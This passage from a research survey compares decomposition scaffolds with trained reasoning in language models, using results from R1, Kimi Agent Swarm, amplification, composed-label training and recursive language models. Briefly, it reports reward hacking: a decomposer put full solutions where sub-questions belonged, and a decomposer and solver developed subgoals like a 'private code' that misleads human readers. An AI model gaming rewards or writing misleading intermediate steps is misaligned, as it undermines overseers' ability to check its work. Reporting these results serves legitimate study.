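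The model DeepSeek released, R1, did have examples to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next, it combined the best responses from that model with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned on them. A last round of reinforcement learning covered general use as well as reasoning.

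An outcome reward also does nothing to keep reasoning short. The Kimi Team alternated between ordinary reinforcement learning and periods in which a correct answer earned no reward if the response exceeded a length limit. The limit applied only to problems the model already solved often enough. *Kimi K2.5* reports that this cut the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25 to 30% with almost no loss of accuracy. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common, so many of the steps the model had learned to write were unnecessary. Models trained under a permanent limit often fail to use extra tokens on harder problems.

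DeepSeek compared its models with earlier versions and with other companies' models, but not with the same base model in a scaffold that split the problems for it. We therefore can't tell from R1's large gains how much a good scaffold could have achieved without the training.

### Rewarding sub-questions that help

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes no progress on problems that the model never solves. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, use sub-questions to get some successful attempts at such problems. They train one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to split problems and another copy to solve them.

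The decomposer learns without any examples. It writes sub-questions, and a solver attempts the original problem several times with those sub-questions in its prompt. The decomposer gets a reward of 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and its response has the right format, and 0 otherwise.

The details of this reward strongly affected what the decomposer learned. When the researchers dropped the format requirement and rewarded success on a single attempt, it learned to solve the problem in the space meant for sub-questions. One test problem describes a class of 50 students, of whom 28 join a maths club, 21 join a science club and 6 join neither, and asks how many join both. This decomposer wrote out the whole calculation and the answer, 5. The one trained with the intended reward wrote two broad questions about applying set theory and setting up equations.

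Those questions are closer to hints than to subproblems, because answering them does not produce numbers that a composition rule could combine. The trained decomposer typically wrote two such questions, in 50 to 60 tokens. They still helped an untrained Qwen, whose chance of solving a problem in at least one of several attempts averaged 38.2% over four tests, compared with 34.2% when the sub-questions came from an untrained decomposer.

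The second copy of Qwen then trained on the problems by ordinary reinforcement learning. When its average reward on a problem was too low, it tried again with the sub-questions in its prompt. Chen and colleagues selected some of the successful solutions and trained the model to write them from the problem alone, so the finished solver needs neither the decomposer nor the sub-questions. The table gives average accuracy over eight maths tests for Qwen and three other models trained with the same decomposer.

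| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With sub-questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 23.4% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.8% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B still scored only 23.2% when ordinary training used twice as many attempts per problem, so extra sampling does not explain its gain from training to decompose. The other three models gained only about a point. Much of Qwen's improvement came from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, competition tests with just 30 problems each. On the hardest of the eight tests, it did slightly worse than with ordinary training.

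Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to imitate another model's solutions, which lowered its average score to 18.3%. Adding the decomposer's sub-questions to those solutions lowered it slightly further, to 17.7%. They suggest that learning to split a problem may not help a model solve it. Vicuna's results are consistent with this, since it learned to split problems but still failed at solving them.

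The researchers also compared the method with external decomposition by training another copy of Qwen with sub-questions in every training and test prompt. On AIME 2024, this copy was ahead for the first 100 training steps, but then stopped improving and fell behind the model without them. Chen and colleagues think it came to depend on the hints and explored less. The result comes from one model on 30 problems.

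### Are correct subgoals the ones a solver can use?

Chen and colleagues trained their decomposer against a solver because they had no correct splits to show it. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) had correct splits, and in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* they asked whether a decomposer should simply learn to copy them. In their tasks, the models get examples of inputs and outputs and must write a program that turns each input into its output. For instance, the program that turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] subtracts 2 from each number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. The decomposer's first subgoal should be the list after the subtraction, [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A second model, the solver, then writes the part of the program that produces this list.

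A decomposer trained to copy correct subgoals might write [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] instead. Three of the five numbers are right, so the training method counts this as a small error. But none of the solver's operations can produce that list, because none can turn the two 1s in the input into different numbers.

Zenkner and colleagues therefore froze the solver's weights and rewarded the decomposer for subgoals that made the solver more likely to write the correct piece of program. They also kept training the decomposer on correct subgoals. Without that training, it produced degenerate subgoals and the system solved less than 20% of tasks.

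The next table compares the two kinds of training on two sets of list-processing tasks. The solver and search procedure are the same throughout. The first two percentages are for single steps, and the last is for whole tasks.

| Test | Decomposer's training | Subgoal is correct | Solver writes correct program | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | Correct subgoals only | 79.2% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
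| Deepcoder | With solver feedback | 31.7% | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| Lambdabeam | Correct subgoals only | 69.9% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Lambdabeam | With solver feedback | 33.7% | 61.9% | 64.9% |

Solver feedback made the decomposer's subgoals much less accurate but more useful. In this study, a subgoal counts as correct if it matches the output of the correct program for that step. On Deepcoder, the solver wrote the correct program on 87.2% of steps but received the correct subgoal on only 31.7%. It therefore wrote the correct program from an incorrect subgoal on at least 55% of steps. This is possible because the system never checks the program's output against the subgoal. The two models seem to have developed something like a private code, so a person who read the subgoals as a record of the work would often be misled.

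Correct subgoals still work best overall. With those from a reference decomposition, the solver solved 94.7% of Deepcoder tasks and 89.6% of Lambdabeam tasks, far more than with either decomposer. But out of 2,000 tasks in each set, including some with longer programs, there were about 63 in Deepcoder and 110 in Lambdabeam that the solver failed with correct subgoals and solved with subgoals from the decomposer trained with feedback. Nearly all of those solutions used a different program from the reference one.

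The benefit depends on having more than one way to split a task. In Robustfill, a set of text-editing tasks where each step must produce the next part of the output, the solve rate was 94.1% with either decomposer.

Zenkner and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 Deepcoder tasks. Before training, it solved 5 tasks directly and 15 when it wrote and followed its own subgoals. After fine-tuning on correct subgoals and programs, it solved 56. Another 250 training steps raised this to 61 with correct subgoals, or to 69 with solver feedback instead. The score of 15 shows what external decomposition achieved without training, but the gain from 15 to 56 came from training the solver as well as the decomposer. The advantage of solver feedback is less certain. The model trained with it solved 13 tasks that the model given further training on correct subgoals missed, but missed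 5 that the other solved, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

### Turning many calls into one

In each of these systems, the decomposer or solver still writes intermediate text. Shin and colleagues instead trained a model to give the answers that a multi-call procedure had produced, without writing intermediate text first.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train models for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge, such as designing a transit system. A person who cannot do the whole task may still be able to divide it, pass the parts to copies of a model and combine the answers. The person and the copies together should do better than one copy, so the model can learn from what they produce, and the process is then repeated with the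 improved model.

Let $H$ be the human expert, $X$ the model, and $\text{Amplify}^{H}(X)$ the expert working with the model's help. Four processes run at the same time:

1. The expert takes a question, asks the model several sub-questions and combines its answers. A program records every decision.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from these records to imitate the expert.
3. $H'$ takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with the help of $X$.
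4. $X$ learns to give those answers from the original questions alone.

As $X$ improves, it answers harder sub-questions, so $H'$ and $X$ together can answer harder questions, which $X$ is then trained to answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the method as continually training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. The proposal it discusses also has the human and model together inspect the model as it changes during training.

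One of the test tasks resembles a shell game with up to 64 cups and a shuffle that repeats as many as 63 times. The model sees what a single shuffle does and must say where a given cup ends up. For an even number of shuffles, the rule for splitting is

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big),$$

where $\sigma^{k}(x)$ is the position of cup $x$ after $k$ shuffles. To find a cup after ten shuffles, the expert asks where it is after five, then where a cup starting from that position is after five more. An odd number takes one extra shuffle at the end. A model that can handle $k$ shuffles can therefore help to answer questions about $2k+1$, and five such extensions go from one shuffle to 63. The other four tasks involve chains of definitions, sums over patterns, routes through a network and labels in a set of trees.

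The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks nearly as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

The expert in these experiments was a short program rather than a person, and Christiano and colleagues chose tasks with a known rule for splitting. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can divide messy real tasks.

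Throughout training, $X$ was less accurate than the multi-call procedure built from $X$ and $H'$, because it was learning to imitate that procedure. But $X$ alone needed less computation to answer a question than the procedure, which made between 3 and 10 calls to each model. Anyone checking $X$'s answers can no longer see the decomposition, and $X$ may reach its answer by a completely different method from the one it learned from.

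System 2 distillation, a technique from 2024, applies a single round of this idea to language models. The name comes from psychology, where System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking and System 1 is fast, automatic thinking. The model answers a question several times by a slow method, and the researchers then fine-tune the same model to give the majority answer directly, without the steps. They don't need to know the correct answers, because they treat agreement between attempts as a sign of quality.

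The results for Llama 2 70B varied widely by task. On joining the last letters of words, the model scored 30.0% when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first restated the question in a separate call. After training on the answers from that two-call method, it scored 98.0% in one call. Much of this gain came from training on answers of any kind, since the model reached 69.5% when trained on the majority vote of its own direct answers. On predicting whether a coin is heads up after a series of flips, training preserved the benefit of the extra call without adding to it. The trained model scored 75.7%, compared with 77.2% for the two-call method.

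Another of the slow methods, unlike restating, did split the question. To judge which of two responses was better, the model listed several criteria, scored the responses on each one and averaged the scores. This took five to six times as much computation as an ordinary judgement. After training, the model gave its verdict in four tokens and agreed with human judges more often than the full procedure did.

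The technique failed with chain of thought on GSM8K, where the trained model did poorly when it had to answer without steps. About 43% of the majority answers it learned from were wrong, which probably contributed. The calculations may also be too long for a single pass, and training on final answers doesn't remove that limit. The judging task is different because its criteria are independent, so a network can consider them in parallel.

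Reasoning models may be better suited than ordinary models to learning from their own reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that reasoning models trained this way can solve hard problems with little more computation than a direct answer takes, and still do better than ordinary models. The performance of ordinary models collapsed when they had to rely on their own reasoning instead of imitating another model's.

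### Training a model to direct sub-agents

In the Kimi Team's Agent Swarm, the trained model, called the orchestrator, still uses separate calls to sub-agents and learns when to make them. The team trains only the orchestrator, because if the sub-agents changed too, it would be hard to tell whether a poor result came from a bad assignment or from poor work on a good one. To save computation, the team trains the orchestrator with small sub-agents first and larger ones later.

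A reward for the final result alone left the orchestrator inclined to do everything itself. The Kimi Team therefore added two temporary rewards:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the whole task, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. On its own, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ would encourage the orchestrator to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, which leaves only $r_{\text{perf}}$ in the reward.

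The orchestrator also works under a limit on critical steps, a measure of how long the task takes when sub-agents work at the same time. At each stage, the measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right).$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which take 5, 8 and 20 steps. The count is 21, which is the orchestrator's step plus the slowest sub-agent's 20. If the orchestrator divides the sub-agents' 33 steps equally, the count drops to 12. Adding a fourth sub-agent would lower the count only if it took work from the slowest one. The training tasks include searches across many sources and work on large sets of documents. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to use sub-agents, but a single agent would struggle to finish within the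 limits.

The table compares Agent Swarm with K2.5 working alone on two tests of web research and one that Moonshot designed for swarms.

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster. In its online summary of *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot reports that total running time fell by 80% in its internal tests.

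On BrowseComp, most of the swarm's improvement in accuracy can be achieved without a swarm. A single K2.5 agent scored 74.9% when a program discarded its history whenever the context became too full. The swarm scored 3.5 points higher than that agent, and 17.8 points higher than a single agent without this program. The Kimi Team describes the swarm as a way of managing context, since each sub-agent keeps its own notes and returns only what the orchestrator needs.

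The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other industrial system whose developer had publicly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Code also lets a model delegate to sub-agents, but its documentation is not evidence that Anthropic trained the model this way. Moonshot's later K2.6 can use up to 300 sub-agents, three times as many as K2.5, but the survey treats that figure as a product description, not a reproducible training result.

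The main results for K2.5 don't include an untrained orchestrator with the same sub-agents, so they can't separate the effect of training from that of the scaffold. The closest evidence is a training graph in which the orchestrator's accuracy rises steadily as it uses more sub-agents in parallel. This suggests training improved on the scaffold alone, but the graph covers only training tasks that the Kimi Team designed to favour parallel work.

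## Which makes fewer errors when the two are compared directly?

When people split a problem correctly and supply a correct rule for combining the answers, a model given one piece per call usually makes fewer errors than the same model trained to answer the whole problem at once. Training has done better where the rule for combining answers was faulty, and on some questions that needed four answers in a row. Much of this evidence comes from one study, because researchers rarely compare the two approaches directly.

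### What a fair test holds equal

A fair test starts from one base model, since otherwise a difference in scores may come from the models' size or pre-training. It also gives both methods the same information about how to split the task. A scaffold that receives a reference decomposition with every question has information that a trained model must infer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a task with a large table of investors where this information made a big difference. A split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 for 16% more money. Frameworks that found their own split gained at most 6.6 points, at roughly two to five times the cost.

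Computation should be equal too, as it was when Tran and Kiela gave single models and teams the same limit on thinking tokens. Training complicates this because most of its cost comes before the first question. If training costs $T$, a scaffold costs $c_s$ per question and the trained model costs $c_t$, then training becomes the cheaper option after

$$N = \frac{T}{c_s - c_t}$$

questions. *AgentArk* (2026), which trains one model to imitate the results of a debate between several agents, makes this trade deliberately: it spends more computation beforehand so that the finished model can answer in a single response.

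A comparison should test both methods on the same problems, including those where one method has a known weakness. Leaving out problems that the scaffold's composition rule can't handle would make the scaffold look better than it is.

### Training on answers built from parts

Shin and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. Their training method is related to iterated amplification, but it uses a supplied split instead of an expert who decides how to divide each question. It starts with a model that can already solve small problems, then repeats these steps:

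1. The current model answers the subproblems of a larger problem, using earlier answers in later questions where necessary.
2. The composition rule combines the answers into a label for the larger problem.
3. An optional filter rejects some labels because of their form or because the rule fails on that kind of problem.
4. The model trains on the larger problems and their labels, along with some small problems so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

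Each round introduces larger problems. Three of the tasks use transformers with only 14.2 million parameters. In grid navigation, the model finds a route through a chain of rooms, and the rule joins the routes through single rooms with the moves along the corridors between them. To add long numbers, the rule cuts them into blocks and writes the block sums side by side. To find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string, the rule keeps the longer of the runs found in two shorter strings.

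The other two tasks use Qwen3.5 language models. In one, the model writes a chain of text-processing commands in Bash, a language for controlling a computer. It might answer "output the first 5 lines" with `head -5` and "sort in descending order" with `sort -r`, and the rule joins them into `head -5 | sort -r`. In the other, the model answers multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, which come with annotated sub-questions.

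As a control, Shin and colleagues trained the same models on their own direct answers to the larger problems. After the last round, these models still scored 0% on every grid with more than one room and every sum with more than seven digits. The models trained on composed labels scored 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms and 93.7% on sums of 8 to 23 digits.

### How wrong the labels can be

Let $\epsilon$ be the share of composed labels with at least one wrong sub-answer, and $\xi$ the share that would be wrong even with correct sub-answers. When all the sub-answers are correct, the label is simply what the rule produces from correct sub-answers. A wrong label therefore requires a wrong sub-answer, a failure of the rule, or both, so the share of wrong labels, $\rho$, satisfies

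$$\rho \leq \epsilon + \xi.$$

This holds whether or not the errors are independent, but their overlap affects $\epsilon$. Suppose each problem has ten parts and the model gets each part right 90% of the time. If all ten parts fail on the same tenth of the problems, 90% of the labels can still be right, but if each part fails on a different tenth, every label contains an error.

Composed labels are more accurate than direct answers whenever $\epsilon + \xi$ is lower than the model's error rate on whole problems. In the first round of the Bash task, 91% of composed labels were correct, compared with 8% of direct answers.

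Shin and colleagues also prove that the trained model's error rate is at most $2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rate at which the training labels are wrong. They assume that the network can represent the correct function, and that it has unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The correct function disagrees with the labels at rate $\rho$, so the model that fits the labels best disagrees with them at most that often. Adding the labels' own error rate gives the bound of $2\rho$. The bound covers only the kinds of problems that pass the filter.

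If a scaffold returns the composed answer instead of using it to train a model, its error rate on those problems is $\rho$. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that training on composed answers will produce fewer errors than using them directly. A trained model can be more accurate than its labels, but only if it learns something that isn't consistently correct in the labels.

### Skipping the training

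In an appendix, Shin and colleagues tested the scaffold itself by having the initial model answer each subproblem separately and then combining the answers with the rule. They applied the rule to every test problem, even where it was invalid. The table compares the results with direct answers from the initial model and the trained model.

| Test problems | Initial model, direct | Initial model, split supplied | Trained model, direct |
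|---|---|---|---|
| Grid routes, 2–13 rooms | 0.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% |
| Addition, 8–23 digits | 0.0% | 23.2% | 93.7% |
| Longest run, 11–83 symbols | 59.8% | 87.9% | 97.6% |
| Bash, 2–6 commands | 5.2% | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| MuSiQue, 9B model, 2 hops | 43.1% | 63.4% | 59.2% |
| MuSiQue, 9B model, 3 hops | 39.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% |
| MuSiQue, 9B model, 4 hops | 38.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% |

The scaffold did better on grids and Bash, where the rule is always valid. The initial model could already write 118 of the 119 Bash commands, so the joined commands were unlikely to contain errors. The scaffold's lead also grew with problem size. It scored 76.5% to the trained model's 47.0% on grids with 13 rooms, and 92.9% to 82.6% on Bash problems with six commands.

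The trained model had particular trouble combining commands that it had practised only one at a time. Shin and colleagues kept 30 commands out of the training pipelines. Accuracy was 88% on pipelines of commands that had appeared together in training, but 46% on pipelines made entirely of those 30. The model could still write the 30 commands when asked for them separately, so a scaffold would probably have lost much less accuracy.

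### Why training won at addition

The correct answer to 1160 + 2245 is 3405. The scaffold splits the problem into 11 + 22 and 60 + 45, and the model correctly answers 33 and 105. The rule for combining the answers then writes them side by side, giving 33105. It should have carried the 1 from 105 into the left block, making 34 and 05.

Only 23.3% of the test sums had no carry between blocks, and the scaffold solved 23.2% of all the sums, so nearly all its errors came from the rule. The filter removed every training problem with a carry between blocks, so the model saw few wrong labels. The model still saw carries inside blocks and apparently learned to carry at other positions too, because it solved many sums that the rule got wrong. A model that Shin and colleagues trained without the filter reached only 33.5% accuracy.

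The scores overstate the advantage of training. The filter detects a bad sum by checking whether a block's answer has too many digits, and a program that can check this can also carry the extra digit to the next block. Since the model's sub-answers were almost always correct, a scaffold that did this would probably solve nearly every sum, but Shin and colleagues did not test one.

The rule for the longest run is harder to repair. If the two halves are 01111 and 11200, the longest run is six 1s, but the rule returns four because the run crosses the boundary. The answers for the two halves don't include the lengths of the runs at their edges, so the scaffold would need to collect those too. Training only partly solved this problem. When a run across the boundary was three symbols longer than any run in either half, the trained model's accuracy was close to zero. The model still scored 97.6%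 overall because such strings were rare in the test.

### Why four hops were different

On MuSiQue, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63.4% on two-hop questions to 43.9% on four-hop questions with the scaffold, but only from 59.2% to 51.5% with training. More hops give the scaffold more chances to pass on a wrong answer. But on four-hop questions, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) still did better with the scaffold (36.8%) than with training (30.4%), and the 4-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way.

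The training may also have made the model better at reading the passages, which would help it with or without a split. The scaffold used the initial model, which had been trained on 1,024 single-hop questions. By the third round, the 9-billion-parameter model had also been trained on two- and three-hop questions. When it then followed the annotated splits to label new four-hop questions, 70.5% of the accepted labels were correct. That figure isn't directly comparable with the test scores, because it excludes labels the filter rejected and uses questions from MuSiQue's training set. Still, it suggests that training the model and then giving it the split could beat either method alone.

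Correct answers didn't always come from the annotated steps. In that round, 36.8% of all accepted labels were correct but had at least one sub-answer that differed from the annotated one. These made up about half of the correct labels. Some of these sub-answers may have been other names for the same thing, because the check did not accept alternative wordings.

### A head start for reinforcement learning

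Composed labels can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned models on these labels for 512 problems, using just 24 updates, and then trained them further with ordinary outcome rewards. One task was to apply a chain of functions to a string, such as adding hyphens between the letters and then rotating the result. The other was to write Python programs that apply three functions in order.

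| Test problems | Initial model, direct | Initial model, split supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, five functions | 0.0% | 77.3% | 11.5% | 19.2% |
| Strings, four functions | 0.2% | 85.4% | 38.7% | 50.1% |
| Strings, four functions that keep the length | 0.0% | 90.0% | 47.5% | 61.7% |
| Python, three functions | 3.3% | 92.2% | 22.1% | 55.6% |

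Without the head start, the model never solved the longest string problems, those with five functions, and so never earned a reward, even with twice the generation budget. The head start worked even though 23% of the labels for five-function problems were wrong. In Python, reinforcement learning without the head start reached 54.3%, but used twice as much generated text.

In all four cases, though, the untrained model was still far more accurate when the split was supplied. The string tasks are especially informative because the trained model also writes the intermediate strings. At each step, a program shows the trained model the whole chain, the next function and the strings so far, while the scaffold shows only one function and one string. If an error is equally likely at each of five functions, 77.3% accuracy implies about 95% per function, and 19.2% implies about 72%. The initial model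 had only seen chains of one or two functions, so it was familiar with the scaffold's short questions but not with longer chains. The training runs were short, and longer ones might have narrowed the gap.

### What the comparison leaves unequal

The scaffold received a reference decomposition for every test problem, while the trained model received none. The scaffold's results therefore show how well the initial model does when the planning is done for it. It would probably do worse if it had to decompose the problem itself, as in most real uses. The scaffold also made one call per subproblem, so a route through 13 rooms took 13 calls, while the trained model needed only one after its training.

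In the main comparison, the trained model also had to answer without writing any steps, so its worse results don't show that a reasoning model would do worse than the scaffold.

A comparison can also give both approaches the same number of training examples. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) does this with networks of about 12,000 parameters. The task is to multiply two pairs of numbers, add the products and keep only the last digit. One network trained on 160 complete problems. The alternative was a pipeline of two networks, one trained on 80 multiplications and the other on 80 additions. The pipeline scored higher in all ten repetitions under both training settings, by an average of 50 points in one and 68 in the other.

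A network trained on the 160 complete problems still failed to learn the general rule, even when it also learned to write the two products before the answer. The pipeline's advantage therefore came from how much of each task its examples covered. Eighty examples cover most of the 100 possible additions of two digits, but 160 examples cover very few combinations of four numbers. The researchers chose the split, so this experiment also favours decomposition when somebody already knows how to divide the task.

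### Recursive language models, with and without training

Zhang and colleagues studied much larger models on much longer inputs. In their recursive language models, the top-level model explores a stored prompt by writing code. After each piece of code runs, the model sees only a shortened printout and writes more code, until the code sets a variable that holds the final answer. The code can call a model inside a loop, so a few lines can send each part of a long document to a separate call. The full text never has to fit in the top-level model's context window.

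The tests used questions about software repositories (CodeQA), research questions with 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and two versions of OOLONG. OOLONG requires classifying nearly all the entries in a long list and then counting or comparing them. OOLONG-Pairs requires finding every pair of entries that meets a condition. In the table, an asterisk marks scores where some or all of the inputs were too long for the model.

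| Model and set-up | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0* | 0.0* | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, scaffold without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, full scaffold | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 4.0* | 0.0* | 0.0* | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, full scaffold | 26.0 | 2.0 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| RLM-Qwen3-8B, full scaffold | 32.0 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 5.2 |

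GPT-5 is already a reasoning model, so these results show what a scaffold adds to trained-in decomposition. On BrowseComp-Plus, the scaffold made the task possible, since the documents contain 6 to 11 million tokens and GPT-5's context window holds 272,000. Most of the gain came without sub-calls, because code could search the documents and print the relevant parts. Sub-calls mattered more on OOLONG, where code alone can't reliably classify the entries. GPT-5 scored lower there with the code environment and no sub-calls than it did unaided.

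OOLONG is the fairest of the four comparisons because the input fits in GPT-5's context window and the model could make some progress alone. The full scaffold gained 12.5 points and raised the average cost per question from $0.14 to $0.43. GPT-5 made the top-level decisions, but the sub-calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the improvement did not come from using a stronger model.

RLM-Qwen3-8B is a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained to use the scaffold. They recorded a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, working on 750 tasks three times each, and removed the runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left about 1,000. A program then corrected common mistakes in how the larger model had returned its answers, and they trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the individual turns. The training tasks were unrelated to the four tests.

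The paper's summary reports that the trained model outperformed "the underlying Qwen3-8B model by 28.3% on average." This figure fits the scores only if the baseline is the untrained model in the same scaffold, rather than Qwen3-8B alone. Training raised the scores on the four tests by 23%, 600%, 33% and 21%. The median of these gains is about 28%, while the mean is 169%. The average score was 1.0 for Qwen3-8B alone, 14.1 for the untrained model in the scaffold, and 20.8 after training.

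The scaffold therefore contributed about twice as many points as the training, though the model alone could not read many of the inputs. The training also made the scaffold cheaper to use, cutting the average cost per OOLONG question from $0.19 to $0.04. Training took 48 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $144, which the savings would cover after about 960 such questions, not counting the cost of recording the larger model.

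Zhang and colleagues showed that training and scaffolding can work together. But they did not train Qwen3-8B for the same tasks without the scaffold, so their results don't establish which would make fewer errors on its own.

### Giving both the same hints

A test on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long problems with interdependent parts, comes closer to giving each method the same information. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 alone and in the scaffold, each with and without hints on how to split the problems. The scaffold hints tell the model to list the parts and their dependencies, send each part to a sub-call, and check each answer before using it. The hints for GPT-5.2 alone are similar but leave out the details about sub-calls.

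| GPT-5.2 | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| Alone, with hints | 28.6% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% | 19.1% | 30.0% |
| Scaffold | 50.6% | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Scaffold, with hints | 65.6% | 32.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Hints on how to split a problem raised the scaffold's overall score by 15 points but lowered GPT-5.2's score without the scaffold by 10. In most subjects, then, the hints were of little use unless the model could also work on the parts separately. Zhang and colleagues think the model gets confused when it has to carry out the whole plan in one chain of thought.

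Maths was the exception, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest (37.0%) when it had hints but no scaffold. The scaffold without hints solved almost nothing. The paper's claim that the scaffold with hints beats the base model in every subject is true only when the base model has no hints. Code may also have contributed to the large gains in chess and logic, since it can track a position exactly. The scaffold could also make many more model calls, so the test controls for information better than for computation.

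### GPT-4.1 beside a reasoning model

*Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, June 2025), from IBM and ETH Zurich, directly compares a scaffolded model with a reasoning model. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, four tools that it could use at any point. Each tool is a separate call to the same model with its own instructions. One breaks down the question, another recalls similar problems, a third checks the current answer, and the last finds a faulty step and suggests another approach.

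On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, GPT-4.1 scored 26.7% alone and 43.3% with the tools. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.6%. Ebouky and colleagues say the result supports the idea that models already gain much of their reasoning ability in pre-training, and that either a scaffold or reinforcement learning can bring it out.

The near tie is suggestive, but the comparison meets few of the conditions for a fair test. GPT-4.1 and o1-preview are different models, and the test did not give them equal computation. The tool instructions also allowed GPT-4.1 to write code, so some of its improvement may have come from calculation instead of better reasoning. With the tools, GPT-4.1 solved 13 of 30 problems (43.3%), five more than it solved alone. With so few problems, the uncertainty in that score is about 18 points in either direction.

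Separate calls seem to help more than similar advice in a single prompt. On 50 other maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 52.8% alone, 66.0% when one prompt told it to follow a list of reasoning stages, and 80.0% with the tools. Smaller models gained less. On the three main maths tests, the tools raised the average score by 17.4 points for Llama 3.3 70B but only 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

### The same model before and after training

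*Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* avoids the problem of different base models by testing prompting and training on the same ones. The researchers tested each model with an ordinary chain of thought and with a prompt that makes it list subproblems first. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy for each format. The models had no reference decompositions, so they had to find the split themselves in every case. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition maths problems.

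| Model | Chain of thought | Subproblems first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before this training | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 42.7% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 37.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on hard problems | 49.9% | 51.3% |

Prompting both models to split problems into subproblems made them perform worse before they were trained to do so. After that training, they outperformed copies trained on chains of thought when given the same prompt. This suggests that prompted decomposition can fail because the model has had too little training on the format, even when the format is useful.

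The paper's headline gain of 8.6 points is the difference between the two trained copies of Qwen3-4B. But training on chains of thought had lowered the model's score, so the gain over the original model's chain of thought was only 3.4 points. In the run on hard problems, giving both copies equal computation, with 32 attempts at each training problem, cut the lead to 1.4 points.

When the researchers allowed 1,024 attempts at each test problem, spreading the attempts over more alternative ways of splitting it solved more problems than using 1,024 separate chains of thought. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a user would need some way to recognise the correct answer.

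The trained model often did not work through every subproblem it had listed. Before training, 72.1% of its responses explicitly worked through them all, but after training on hard problems only 42.6% did. When the researchers rewarded correct answers only if the response covered every subproblem, that share rose to 92.1%, but accuracy fell from 51.3% to 45.2%. The model seems to have used its list partly as a set of hints rather than as a plan to follow in full.

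## How do trainers use steps to reward and correct reasoning?

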